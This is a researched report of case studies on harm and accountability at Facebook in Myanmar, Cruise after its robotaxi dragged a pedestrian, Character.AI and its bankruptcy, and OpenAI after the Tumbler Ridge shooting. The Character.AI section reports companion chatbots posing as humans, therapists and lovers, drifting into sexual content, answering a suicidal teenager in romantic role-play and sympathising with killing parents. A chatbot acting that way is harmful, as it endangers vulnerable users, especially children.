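Facebook's most visible change was hiring more people who could read Burmese. In June 2018 it told US legislators that it had added "dozens" of reviewers over two years, but a later book by two journalists put the total at five in April 2018, for 18 million users. In August 2018 it banned Min Aung Hlaing, the head of the army, and other officers. DFRLab's *Inauthentic anti-Rohingya Facebook assets in Myanmar removed* (2020) reports that Facebook removed more anti-Rohingya pages in 2020 and attributed at least three of them to members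 of the police. It banned the army as a whole only after the military coup of February 2021. In March 2021, a month after refusing the education project, it adopted a corporate human rights policy based on the UN Guiding Principles.

The UN mission saw improvement from April 2018, and activists in Myanmar later told Amnesty that the company was listening to them more and reviewing some content better. But in March 2022 the campaign group Global Witness submitted eight advertisements in Burmese containing hate speech against the Rohingya, and Facebook approved all eight. The group called Facebook's ability to detect such speech "abysmally poor" (Strangio, 2022, *Facebook Fails to Detect Hate Speech Against Rohingya, Report Claims*).

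Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) describes a larger test. From August 2025 to July 2026, the group collected 232 Facebook posts that it judged serious enough for international law to allow or require restrictions. More than half targeted the Rohingya. Within a month, 132 had disappeared, though their authors may have deleted some of them. The group then reported the remaining 100 from ordinary accounts in Myanmar, and Facebook removed three. It removed another 13 after appeals, leaving 84 of the original 232 posts (36%) online.

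Many of the rejections arrived exactly 96 or 120 hours after the report. Human Rights Myanmar suspects that the system may automatically reject reports that reach a deadline, but it could not rule out other causes, such as batch review. Only about 1% of the posts called openly for imminent violence. That may be a sign of progress, but the group had left out the most dangerous posts, which it reported at once instead of watching for a month. It also tried to measure whether Facebook's ranking still amplifies hatred, but gave up because the platforms released too little data.

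Meta has since weakened some of its protections. In January 2025 it announced a policy of "more speech and fewer mistakes", under which automated systems would focus on illegal content and the most severe violations. Between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025, Facebook's worldwide removals for violence and incitement fell from 11.5 million to 1.4 million, and those for hateful conduct from 12.2 million to 2.5 million. Some of this drop may be an improvement, because wrongful removals silence people. But Meta publishes no separate figures for Myanmar, and it has not published enough for outsiders to tell whether it considered the risks there before making the change.

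The policy also made Facebook rely more on user reports, the part of the system that performed worst in Human Rights Myanmar's test. Of the content removed for hateful conduct, the share that Facebook detected itself fell from 95% to between 66% and 74%.

The danger has also spread to countries where the Rohingya took refuge. New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026) describes how attackers threw petrol bombs at a Rohingya settlement in Johor, Malaysia, in October 2026 after two Facebook clips went viral. The clips appeared to show young Rohingya challenging Malays to a fight, but one of the men shown said that someone had misused his photograph to make them. The police believe the clips triggered the attack.

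## Cruise: a driverless car that dragged a pedestrian, and a company that did not say so

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), made its most damaging decisions within a day, whereas Facebook disregarded warnings about Myanmar for years. On the night of 2 October 2023, one of Cruise's cars hit a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. By the next morning, more than 100 employees had heard about the dragging. Cruise staff briefed federal, state and city officials that day but never brought up the dragging themselves.

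Most of what outsiders know comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company dealt with officials and the press, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined what the car did. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with California's utilities regulator that January, with parts of Exponent's report blacked out.

### Two collisions in three seconds

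At about 9:29 p.m. the empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. When the light turned green, both cars set off. A woman then began to cross the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour without braking, carried her for nearly two seconds and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The Nissan's driver fled.

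The robotaxi hit her 0.78 seconds after she landed. It had braked only in the last quarter of a second and was travelling at 18.6 miles per hour when it struck her and ran over her with its left front wheel. It stopped less than two seconds after the impact. One twentieth of a second later it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Cruise said in a later blog post that its car had "unavoidably" struck her. Exponent was more cautious, concluding that the collision "may not have been avoidable" and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman (2024) disagrees in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, an independent safety analysis, pointing out that by Exponent's calculation, the car would have missed her if it had braked at the moment she landed.

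That would be hard even for a computer, but the car had an earlier cue. Its camera recorded the Nissan hitting her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, and from that speed the robotaxi needed little more than a second to stop. Instead it held its speed and then gently accelerated. The software had checked whether the woman or the Nissan would cross the robotaxi's path, but not whether they might collide with each other. Exponent's figures therefore support Koopman's account of the first impact more than Cruise's.

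### Why a safety manoeuvre caused the second injury

The car's software was supposed to respond to a collision according to its severity and where on the car it happened. A frontal collision with a person called for an emergency stop. The software took this collision for a side impact and selected a milder response, which was to pull over to the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic.

To work out which side had been hit, the software looked up the object's last position from the car's lidar, which maps the surroundings with laser pulses. The woman was lying so low and so close to the bumper that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar. Only one raised leg was in view, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

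The car was already in the outermost lane, so pulling over should still have been harmless. But its digital map misplaced the edge of that lane, so the software calculated that the car had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop. If either the map or the software's classification of the collision had been correct, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

The car could have gone much further, since its programming allowed it to travel up to 100 feet. It stopped because a front wheel spun as the woman's body resisted the car, and the software registered the mismatch between the wheels as a malfunction. A side camera had her legs in view the whole time, but the software never recognised them as a person's.

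Exponent found no failed part or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The design had no reliable way to detect a person under the car. The car was pulling over to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that makes a further crash less likely. Stalled robotaxis had often blocked San Francisco's streets, and Koopman suspects that criticism of this encouraged Cruise to clear the lane quickly. He recommends that a car that has hit something wait for a remote operator before it moves again.

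Cruise overlooked the risk of dragging a pedestrian, but could have predicted it with reasonable care. Its staff described tracking a pedestrian through such a crash as an "insane hypothetical", and the exact chain of events was certainly improbable. But the designers had to ask only whether a person might be under a car that had just hit something, which did not require predicting the Nissan's involvement. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have checked before driving on.

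### The first night

Contractors in Arizona, who monitored the cars remotely, connected to this one within five seconds, while it was still moving. According to Cruise's notes of interviews held about ten days later, one of them said "You could see and hear the bumps", and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them, and found no sign that Cruise had spoken to them before those interviews. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors had done so.

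At 9:49 p.m. Cruise's incident team classed the crash as minor. About half an hour later a contractor at the scene noticed blood and pieces of skin two to three car lengths behind the robotaxi, and photographed the trail. He followed instructions to take his phone to Cruise's premises instead of posting the photos on the usual channel. He thought the instructions were meant to protect the woman's privacy. The photos reached the company's database at 2:23 a.m.

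By 11:31 p.m. Cruise had moved the crash into its most serious category and was paging up to 200 more employees to join an online "war room". The company had a written plan for such emergencies, but at least one employee said staff abandoned it because it was "too manually intensive".

The people in the war room were supposed to find out what had happened and decide what to do, but they soon focused almost entirely on the press. Early news stories reported that a robotaxi had hit a woman, without mentioning the Nissan, and one executive wrote that the company was "under siege". Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, chose a four-second clip that showed only the Nissan hitting her. At 12:53 a.m., Cruise published a statement blaming the Nissan's driver. Its communications staff also drafted a background note to tell reporters that the robotaxi "came to a complete stop immediately" after the impact,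 which the staff apparently believed when they wrote it.

The car's full 45-second recording showed the dragging. It was ready at 2:14 a.m., but nobody received a notification until 6:28. At 3:45, an engineer worked out from the remote operators' data that the car had moved on with the woman beneath it, and told the 77 colleagues then in the war room's chat. Staff discussed the dragging at a 6:00 crisis meeting attended by more than 100 people.

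### What Cruise told reporters and regulators

At 6:45 a.m. the senior leaders considered correcting the public statement and decided against it. One participant recalled the reasoning that Cruise would lose credibility if it edited a statement it had already agreed on. Another employee reported that the leaders were leaning towards not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner". Well into the afternoon, communications staff kept showing reporters a video that ended before the dragging and repeating the "complete stop" line, which senior members of the team now knew was false. CNBC and ABC News were among the outlets that published the line.

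Cruise's approach to regulators was different but still inadequate. Before the first federal briefing, a deputy general counsel called the dragging the "biggest issue". The team decided to play the full video so that nobody could accuse them of "hiding the ball", then wait for questions.

At 10:30 a.m. they met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. The engineer playing the video had a poor connection at home, and the picture kept freezing or going blank. Two participants said he also paused it after the first impact, began answering questions and never restarted it. Nobody mentioned the dragging. A Cruise lawyer wrote to a colleague afterwards that the video had cut out before the car moved again. That afternoon Cruise sent NHTSA the complete recording.

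An hour later the same engineer showed a video to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued Cruise's permit to operate without a driver, but nobody told the officials that the car had dragged a woman. Most of the Cruise staff present said he played the full version. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and one Cruise employee agreed. A forensic search of the engineer's computer did not settle which version he played.

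At 12:40 p.m. engineers presented a detailed analysis to the senior leaders and asked whether to take the whole fleet off the road until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer said no, citing the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Other Cruise cars kept driving in San Francisco with the same software for three more weeks, so the company failed to contain the problem as well as to be candid about it.

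Cruise also had to file a written crash report with NHTSA within a day, describing events before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging wrote the draft. The deputy general counsel who had that morning called the dragging the biggest issue approved a version that left it out.

Only the last meeting of the day went differently. At 3:30 p.m. the video played without trouble for San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials. One official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath, and the Cruise staff said yes. Two of the staff were seeing the full recording for the first time, and one of them described the moment the car set off again as a "jolt of lightning". Less than three hours later, staff learned that the leaders had closed the war room.

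The public learned of the dragging on 6 October from *Forbes*, which had heard about it from a local politician. Cruise had declined to comment. When Cruise's second federal report was due, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was anything new, "In particular, any status on the ped?" The reply concerned only the woman's condition, so he told NHTSA that there were no updates. The DMV received the full recording on 13 October, ten days after the briefing. On 16 October a DMV official told Cruise that it had misled the department's officials, and on 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit.

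### What Quinn Emanuel found

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It blamed "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination" and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Nobody had been in charge of making sure officials learned everything that mattered. Different people attended different briefings, and some went in without knowing about the dragging. The chief legal officer said he didn't know about it during the DMV meeting and had watched the officials' faces instead of the video.

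The firm recommended that a small team under one leader manage any crisis until it is over, and that both a regulatory lawyer and a senior engineer or safety officer approve every crash report. These are sensible steps, but nearly all of them concern the company's relations with officials and the press. None addresses what Cruise owed the woman it had injured, or how it should treat anyone its cars injure in the future.

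Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM, and did not interview the regulators. Koopman advised readers to assume that both reports were as favourable as possible. Even so, the lawyers were harsh by industry standards. Luu, who published detailed notes on the report, thought the behaviour it condemns is normal in technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large ones would have been.

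### The cost of the crash and the cost of the silence

The consequences arrived over 14 months.

| Date | Consequence | Sum | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California suspends the driverless permit | Not applicable | The car's behaviour and the omission |
| November 2023 | Recall of 950 cars for new software | Not published | The car's behaviour |
| By January 2024 | Eleven employees with a part in the briefings leave, including Vogt | Not published | The omission |
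| 14 December 2023 | Cruise announces it will cut 24% of its workforce | Not published | The halt in operations |
| 2024 | Penalty from the California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | The omission |
| May 2024 | Press reports of a settlement with the injured woman | $8 million to $12 million | The injuries |
| 30 September 2024 | NHTSA penalty | $1.5 million | The omission |
| November 2024 | Criminal fine under an agreement with prosecutors | $500,000 | The omission |
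| December 2024 | GM stops funding the robotaxi business | Not published | Cost and competition, according to GM |

The three penalties for withholding information total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company of Cruise's size and well below the reported settlement. Cruise first offered the utilities commission $75,000, when it faced a possible fine of $1.5 million, Fortune (2024) reported. It ended up paying $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

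NHTSA's order also required a plan for better crash reporting and put Cruise under closer supervision for at least two years. During the case, Cruise checked its past crash reports and amended four of them to add missing details about how its software had behaved, so the incomplete reporting was evidently not limited to the pedestrian crash.

The greatest loss was the permit, and its causes are harder to separate. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", and Koopman thought the failure to disclose was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down. This view fits what a political consultant told Cruise the day before the suspension, that the DMV was angry because it did not believe it had seen the full video.

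But the DMV gave two grounds for the suspension, and the first was that Cruise's cars might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved. The DMV had already asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine in August, and NHTSA was investigating three other incidents with pedestrians. Even if Cruise had been entirely candid, it would still have had to rewrite its software, compensate the woman and probably take its cars off the road for a while. Candour might have kept that pause short and saved some executives their jobs.

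Candour might not have saved the business. GM cut its spending on Cruise after the crash, but when it withdrew from robotaxis a year later, it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

### Did Cruise mean to hide it?

Cruise said its staff had meant to disclose the dragging by playing the video, but poor connections had interfered. Quinn Emanuel largely accepted this. It found no proof that anyone had intended to mislead regulators, and thought it implausible that Cruise would send the full recording to one agency while trying to hide it from another. Cruise's staff had also prepared an answer in case NHTSA asked why the car had moved. An employee said that on 3 October he had offered to show the video to the utilities commission. The commission's analyst swore that he had not, but Cruise's internal messages from before the dispute support the employee's account.

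However, two people told Quinn Emanuel that a participant in the DMV meeting had been relieved that the officials missed the dragging, and one recalled the phrase "we dodged a bullet". These accounts were second-hand, and the lawyers noted that relief after the meeting does not prove that anyone had planned to hide the dragging. The accounts do suggest that some staff knew the DMV had missed an essential fact, and nobody contacted the DMV afterwards to supply it.

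Ten months after Quinn Emanuel reported, Cruise accepted responsibility for a federal crime. The charge was providing a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation of the crash, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (Claims Journal, 2024), under which prosecutors file a charge but do not pursue it as long as the company keeps to the terms. A company may sign such an agreement partly to avoid a trial, but Cruise could no longer maintain that the omission from its written report was only an oversight.

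A bad connection does not explain why Cruise kept telling reporters that its car had stopped at once. Its leaders knew about the dragging, discussed whether to correct the record and chose not to, arguing that they owed journalists less than they owed regulators.

The staff may well have been sincere with the regulators about the video. But they had also agreed to discuss the dragging only if someone asked, and officials who had not seen the car move again had no reason to ask. Cruise could therefore keep the dragging from them without anyone deciding to hide it.

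## Character.AI: teenagers harmed by a companion chatbot, settlements and insolvency

Character.AI, a start-up whose chatbots play fictional characters, was losing millions of dollars a month while it faced lawsuits from families. In January 2026 it agreed to settle lawsuits over two teenagers' suicides and other injuries, and that October it filed for bankruptcy. Families who come forward now may find little money left. By contrast, the pedestrian dragged by a Cruise car reportedly received at least $8 million from Cruise, which General Motors was still funding.

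### How a role-play conversation drifts

A companion chatbot is a program that holds open-ended conversations as a friend, a romantic partner or a character from fiction. Character.AI users could invent a character by describing it, and anyone on the platform could then talk to it. The service had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of two hours a day on it, according to a sworn declaration summarised in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026).

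A language model writes the character's lines by predicting what text is likely to come next, given the character's description and the conversation so far. Each reply then becomes part of the conversation used to predict the next one. Suppose a girl tells a chatbot playing a medieval knight that she had a bad day at school, and the knight comforts her. Fifty messages later he swears that nobody else understands her, because devotion suits the story and she has responded to it warmly. If she then writes that she wants to leave this world, a tender farewell may be the most likely next line in a tragic romance. A human friend would stop role-playing at that point, but the program will do so only if its developers have built something that interrupts the story.

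Filters that check one message at a time can miss this, because each of the knight's lines may not look alarming on its own. Sexual content can build up the same way, with each message only slightly more explicit than the last. This can happen even if nobody designed the chatbot to do harm, but designers do decide how long a conversation can run, whether a character may claim to be human, and who can use the service.

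### Sewell Setzer and his mother's lawsuit

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had used Character.AI since the previous spring. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes his mental breakdown as closely tied to a romantic and sexual relationship with one of the platform's characters. He was messaging a chatbot shortly before he died.

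His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. She claimed that the founders had launched a dangerous product and advertised it as safe for children without warning them or their parents of the risks (Roth, 2024, *Character.AI and Google sued after chatbot-obsessed teen's death*). She also alleged in her complaint that chatbots had posed as a real person, a psychotherapist and an adult lover, and that nobody alerted his parents or stopped the conversations when he wrote about suicide.

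The published messages are mixed on whether the chatbot encouraged the boy to kill himself. In one exchange that *The New York Times* printed in 2024, the character told him not to hurt himself. But it replied in the role of a woman who could not bear to lose him, and the app did not yet direct users to a suicide helpline.

Character.AI expressed sympathy and asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that its chatbots' output is speech protected by the US Constitution, and that courts had rejected similar suits over songs, films and games. The company also told reporters that Setzer had rewritten some of the character's replies to make them explicit, which the app allowed. Even if he did, that would explain some of the sexual content but not the missing warning.

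Wondrasek reports in *Character.AI Lawsuits 2026* that in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss the negligence and product liability claims. Product liability law holds companies responsible for unsafe products. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the chats. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. She dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to the website Humanoid Liability.

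The ruling was influential because few courts had considered whether a chatbot is a product. Garcia would still have had to prove at trial that Character.AI had caused Setzer's death.

### Warnings before the first death

Families and state governments opposed to Character.AI allege that it could have foreseen the harm to teenagers. The law firm Wisner Baum, which represents families, describes complaints alleging that the company built the app to foster emotional dependency and "failed to warn of foreseeable risks". State attorneys general went further in a court filing of October 2026, claiming that the company marketed the app as harmless "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

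The public record from before Setzer opened his account supports the weaker claim that the company could have known. In 2021 researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Laura Weidinger, warned that people may trust a human-like chatbot too much and rely on it in unsafe ways. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. The next month a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had died by suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on another app, Chai.

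Character.AI argued in its defence that it offered entertainment. Every chat carried a notice that the characters' words were made up, and users steered the stories themselves. Nobody could have predicted what a boy and a character would write to each other over ten months. Suicide also rarely has a single cause, so a court would have had to consider what else was happening in his life.

The difficulty of predicting one conversation is a poor excuse, though. The designers only had to ask what a character would do when a lonely or suicidal child confided in it, and they could have tested that in an afternoon. On the public evidence, the company at least overlooked the danger. Internal documents might have shown at trial whether it had also ignored warnings from its own staff.

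### Safeguards that followed lawsuits

Over the next 13 months Character.AI made a series of changes, most of them soon after a new lawsuit.

| Date | Change | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A pop-up with a suicide helpline when a user types certain phrases; the company also announces new heads of trust and safety and of content policy | Garcia sues |
| December 2024 | A separate, more restrictive model for users under 18 | Two Texas families sue |
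| March 2025 | A weekly email to parents about their child's use | The company had promised parental tools in December |
| November 2025 | No open-ended chat for users under 18 | Three more lawsuits in September, and a federal inquiry into companion chatbots |

The pop-up was the obvious fix for what had gone wrong in Setzer's case, but it depended on the app recognising a phrase. People in a role-play often speak in veiled terms, as he did in his last messages. When the CBS programme *60 Minutes* tested the app in December 2025 by writing that the user wanted to die, the helpline appeared, but the testers could close it and keep chatting for as long as they liked while still expressing distress.

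The Texas families' lawsuit raised a different danger, alleging among other things that when a 17-year-old complained about limits on his screen time, a chatbot expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. Character.AI responded by giving minors a model less likely to produce sexual or violent replies. In September 2025 the advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative published a test of that model. Adults posing as children, on accounts registered to children, talked with the characters for 50 hours and counted 669 harmful exchanges, an average of one every four and a half minutes. The testers chose the characters and decided what counted as harmful, so the figure does not measure the risk to an ordinary teenager. But it suggests that children using the separate model could still encounter a great deal of harmful content.

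The emails told parents how long their child had spent on the app and with which characters, but left out the messages to respect teenagers' privacy. They might have alerted a parent whose child spent four hours a night with the same character, but they would not have revealed that a child had mentioned suicide in a ten-minute chat. Parents also received the emails only if the teenager added their address.

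Outsiders have little way to check what the new safety staff achieved. The new roles may have led to better rules and quicker reviews, but the company's finances soon threatened any gains. Many employees later left because they doubted the company would survive, according to court papers that 404 Media quoted and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relayed.

The last and by far the largest change came in October 2025, when the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors by 25 November, as Fortune (2025) reported. Colin Adams, who later became chief executive, described a process that took several months. By ending open-ended chat, the company removed the feature behind the harm instead of trying to detect each dangerous conversation. But many teenagers valued the feature, and the company had reason to keep it because it earned its money from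 use.

The restriction's weakness was how it determined users' ages. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026), who sued the company that January, complained that the restriction covered only users who reported being under 18, although Character.AI claimed to have introduced age checks. *60 Minutes* had also found it easy to lie about one's age and reach the adult version, which minors had good reason to do if they wanted to keep their companions.

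Character.AI could have put all of these measures in place before the first lawsuit, and none required a new scientific discovery. Restricting children's access until the company had tested the chatbots with them would have been a reasonable way to contain the harm in October 2024, but the company took another year to restrict access.

### What the settlements bought

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google told federal courts that they had agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits. According to Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, the lawsuits included claims over the suicides of two teenagers. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies disclosed no terms and that their filings contained no admission of liability.

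Google's involvement matters because it could afford to pay. Character.AI's founders had worked at Google on the technology behind chatbots, and in 2024 Google rehired them in a $2.7 billion deal that included a licence to the start-up's technology. Google maintained it had not designed or run the app, but Conway had let claims against Google go ahead too. The public does not know how the two companies divided the cost.

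Settling spared the families years of appeals over whether a chatbot's words are protected speech, and a trial in which lawyers would have examined their children's private messages and mental health. Garcia reached an agreement about 15 months after she sued. The court had scheduled her trial for November 2026. If she had not settled, Character.AI's bankruptcy would have frozen her case against the company weeks before the trial began.

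But confidentiality keeps useful information from everyone else. A trial might have revealed what the company had found in its tests, how often minors wrote about suicide and what staff did about it. Other developers could have used that information to make their products safer, and other families could have used it as evidence. Nobody outside the agreement can judge whether the sums were fair either. In the Wells Fargo case, by contrast, the court published the payment formula and an estimate of the borrowers' losses, so anyone can compare them.

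The money may have compensated the families, but the settlements included no public acknowledgement of what went wrong. The parents had no duty to prolong their grief for the sake of a public inquiry, so it would be unfair to blame them for that. With the families' consent, the company could still have published a technical account of the failures that protected their privacy and left out the children's messages. A court or regulator could also ask for such an account when it approves a settlement involving a child.

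*Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (Levine, 2026) reported in June that families were still filing lawsuits. On 13 August, the law firm Gibbs Mura (2026) announced another suit, alleging addiction, self-harm and sexual exploitation among other injuries. Character.AI was in bankruptcy two months later.

### Too little money, and a queue for it

On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies, the company behind the app, filed for Chapter 11, a US procedure that shields a company from its creditors while it reorganises or sells what it owns. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

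Judging by the figures, operating costs were probably the main cause of the insolvency. Computing alone cost about $10 million a month in 2025, while total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny, which cited 404 Media's account of the court papers. By August 2026 the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Adams said that lawsuits and regulators had also deterred investors, and a company with such losses could not last without investors. The case therefore gives some support to the fear that liability can ruin a small firm, but this firm was in serious trouble anyway.

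Character.AI owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The amount owed to injured users, if any, is not public. The early filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not address how the court would treat the lawsuits. If any of the January settlement money was still unpaid on 12 October, the families owed it probably joined the other creditors.

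Two buyers have since won an auction, subject to the court's approval.

| Buyer | What it would get | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, backed by the investment fund Octave | The app, brand, AI models and adult users' accounts | More than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash |
| Disney | A permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, and some of the company's legal claims | $20 million |

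The prices come from the company's own statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), and the cash figure from The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The prices total about $44.7 million if Disney pays entirely in cash, less than the company's debts. The company expects to complete the sales around 31 December. At the August rate, it would lose more than $20 million between filing and that date.

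Injured people are usually paid only after lenders with a claim on specific assets and the costs of the bankruptcy. They and most other creditors share what remains in proportion to what the company owes them. If $10 million is left for $40 million of such claims, a family with a valid claim for $2 million would receive $500,000. Some suppliers may do better, because the company asked the court for permission to pay up to $2.5 million of old bills to firms that store its data and run its platform. Losing those firms could have destroyed the data and the value of the business.

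The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) reproduces a court notice describing assets sold "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". A buyer on those terms can run the same app without being liable for harm it did to earlier users, who must seek compensation from the sale proceeds instead.

According to Park (2026), in *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits*, *Wired* reported that Disney had asked Character.AI to file for bankruptcy so that Disney could acquire technology without the lawsuits. Disney hired the start-up's previous chief executive before the filing and has said it will hire most of the workforce. There is a reasonable case for such a sale, because creditors of an app that loses millions a month may get even less if nobody buys its assets. But the staff and technology carry on elsewhere, while affected people's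 claims stay with a company that has almost nothing left.

Some people with claims may never hear that they need to act. Character.AI told the court that it did not consider its roughly 163 million past and present users creditors, and that even emailing them would be "cost-prohibitive" (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*). It planned to notify them through its blog and links on its platform. Most users have no claim for injury, so a personal letter to everyone would be wasteful. But the parents of a child who was harmed and then deleted the app are unlikely to read the company's blog, so they could miss the deadline that bankruptcy courts normally set for claims.

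The bankruptcy also froze lawsuits against the company. Such a freeze ordinarily protects only the bankrupt company, so families may still be able to pursue claims against Google. They would have to prove that Google was itself responsible, and people harmed by a start-up without a rich partner would not have this option.

### Who gets the conversations

*Character.AI破产资产处置* (凤凰网, 2026), a report in Chinese, says, citing TechCrunch, that the package offered for sale included private chats, internet addresses, location data and, for some accounts, internal risk scores. Users had told the chatbots about abuse, illness and thoughts of suicide. The records cover about 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million whose holders had declared they were under 18.

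Smirks and Pangs opened the bidding at $10 million. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the offer depended on a court order allowing the transfer of users' chats without asking for their consent again. The bidder was formed in Delaware one day before Character.AI selected it, and Character.AI tried to keep its backer secret. The judge made the company name the backer before he accepted the bid as the auction's starting point.

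The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia had proposed nine conditions for any transfer of data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reported that the company's draft contract for bidders contained none of them. By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale, arguing that a buyer should have to keep the privacy promises Character.AI had made to its users. Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser said families "never imagined those conversations could be auctioned off to the highest bidder".

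In a significant concession on 2 December, the company announced that no under-18 accounts or associated data would go to the buyer. It rejected the description of the deal as a sale to a data broker, saying that Smirks and Pangs would keep the app running and needed the histories so that adults could continue their chats. That is a legitimate reason to transfer the records of people who want to stay, but a weak one for transferring those of someone who stopped using the app two years ago. The company could ask active users for consent the next time they log in.

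The concession probably doesn't protect every child. If the company identifies minors mainly by the age they gave, a 13-year-old who claimed to be 19 will have his conversations transferred with the adults'. The ban on open-ended chat also failed to reach children like him.

Deleting the minors' records would destroy their chats, which are the best evidence of what the app did to them. Setzer's mother could describe his last months in detail partly because she had his messages. A court could have an independent custodian hold the records until the claims are over, let each family obtain its own child's records, and then destroy the rest. The bankruptcy court will hear arguments about the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026.

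## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting: a threat seen and not reported

Character.AI's helpline pop-up appeared only if software recognised certain phrases. OpenAI also has employees read ChatGPT conversations that its software flags. In June 2025 they read conversations in which Jesse Van Rootselaar, a 17-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada, had described gun violence. OpenAI closed her account but did not tell the police.

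On 10 February 2026 she shot and killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed an education assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at her former school, before killing herself. The attack injured another 27 people, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The pupils had no part in her conversations with ChatGPT and could not have known about them.

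### What OpenAI's staff saw in June 2025

An automated system flagged messages that Van Rootselaar had written over several days. About a dozen employees then debated whether to contact the Canadian authorities, The Wall Street Journal reported. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed staff had considered a referral and decided against it. The company's policy required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and OpenAI says her messages did not meet that threshold.

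People disagree about who made the decision. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two employees reviewed the account, thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. British Columbia alleges that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff, according to *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The province relies on whistle-blowers who spoke to the Journal, and no court has tested the claim.

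If the plaintiffs are right, OpenAI ignored a warning from its own reviewers. But if the staff were following the policy, the policy was probably at fault, especially the word "imminent". The attack came almost eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who was sure Van Rootselaar would kill someone one day could have concluded that the rule did not allow a report. An imminence test works for a man who writes that he is driving to his ex-wife's house with a gun, but it can miss someone who prepares for months.

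A report in June might not have prevented the shooting. US prosecutors have charged a man with conspiring in the attack, and they allege that he and Van Rootselaar discussed it from November 2025, so she may have had no definite plan when OpenAI's staff read her messages. The police had also already visited her home several times because of her mental health, and had once seized guns there and later returned them to their lawful owner. But her messages could have given the police a reason to check again whether she could get a gun.

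### From an automated flag to a police report

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT how a gunman might get past the guards at a shopping centre. Under the process described in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories) should flag the message as possibly breaking the rules, and a trained reviewer should then read the surrounding conversation. The reviewer can dismiss the flag if the user has been drafting a thriller, but if the user has been writing about a grudge against people who work there, OpenAI can close the account, and the user can appeal.

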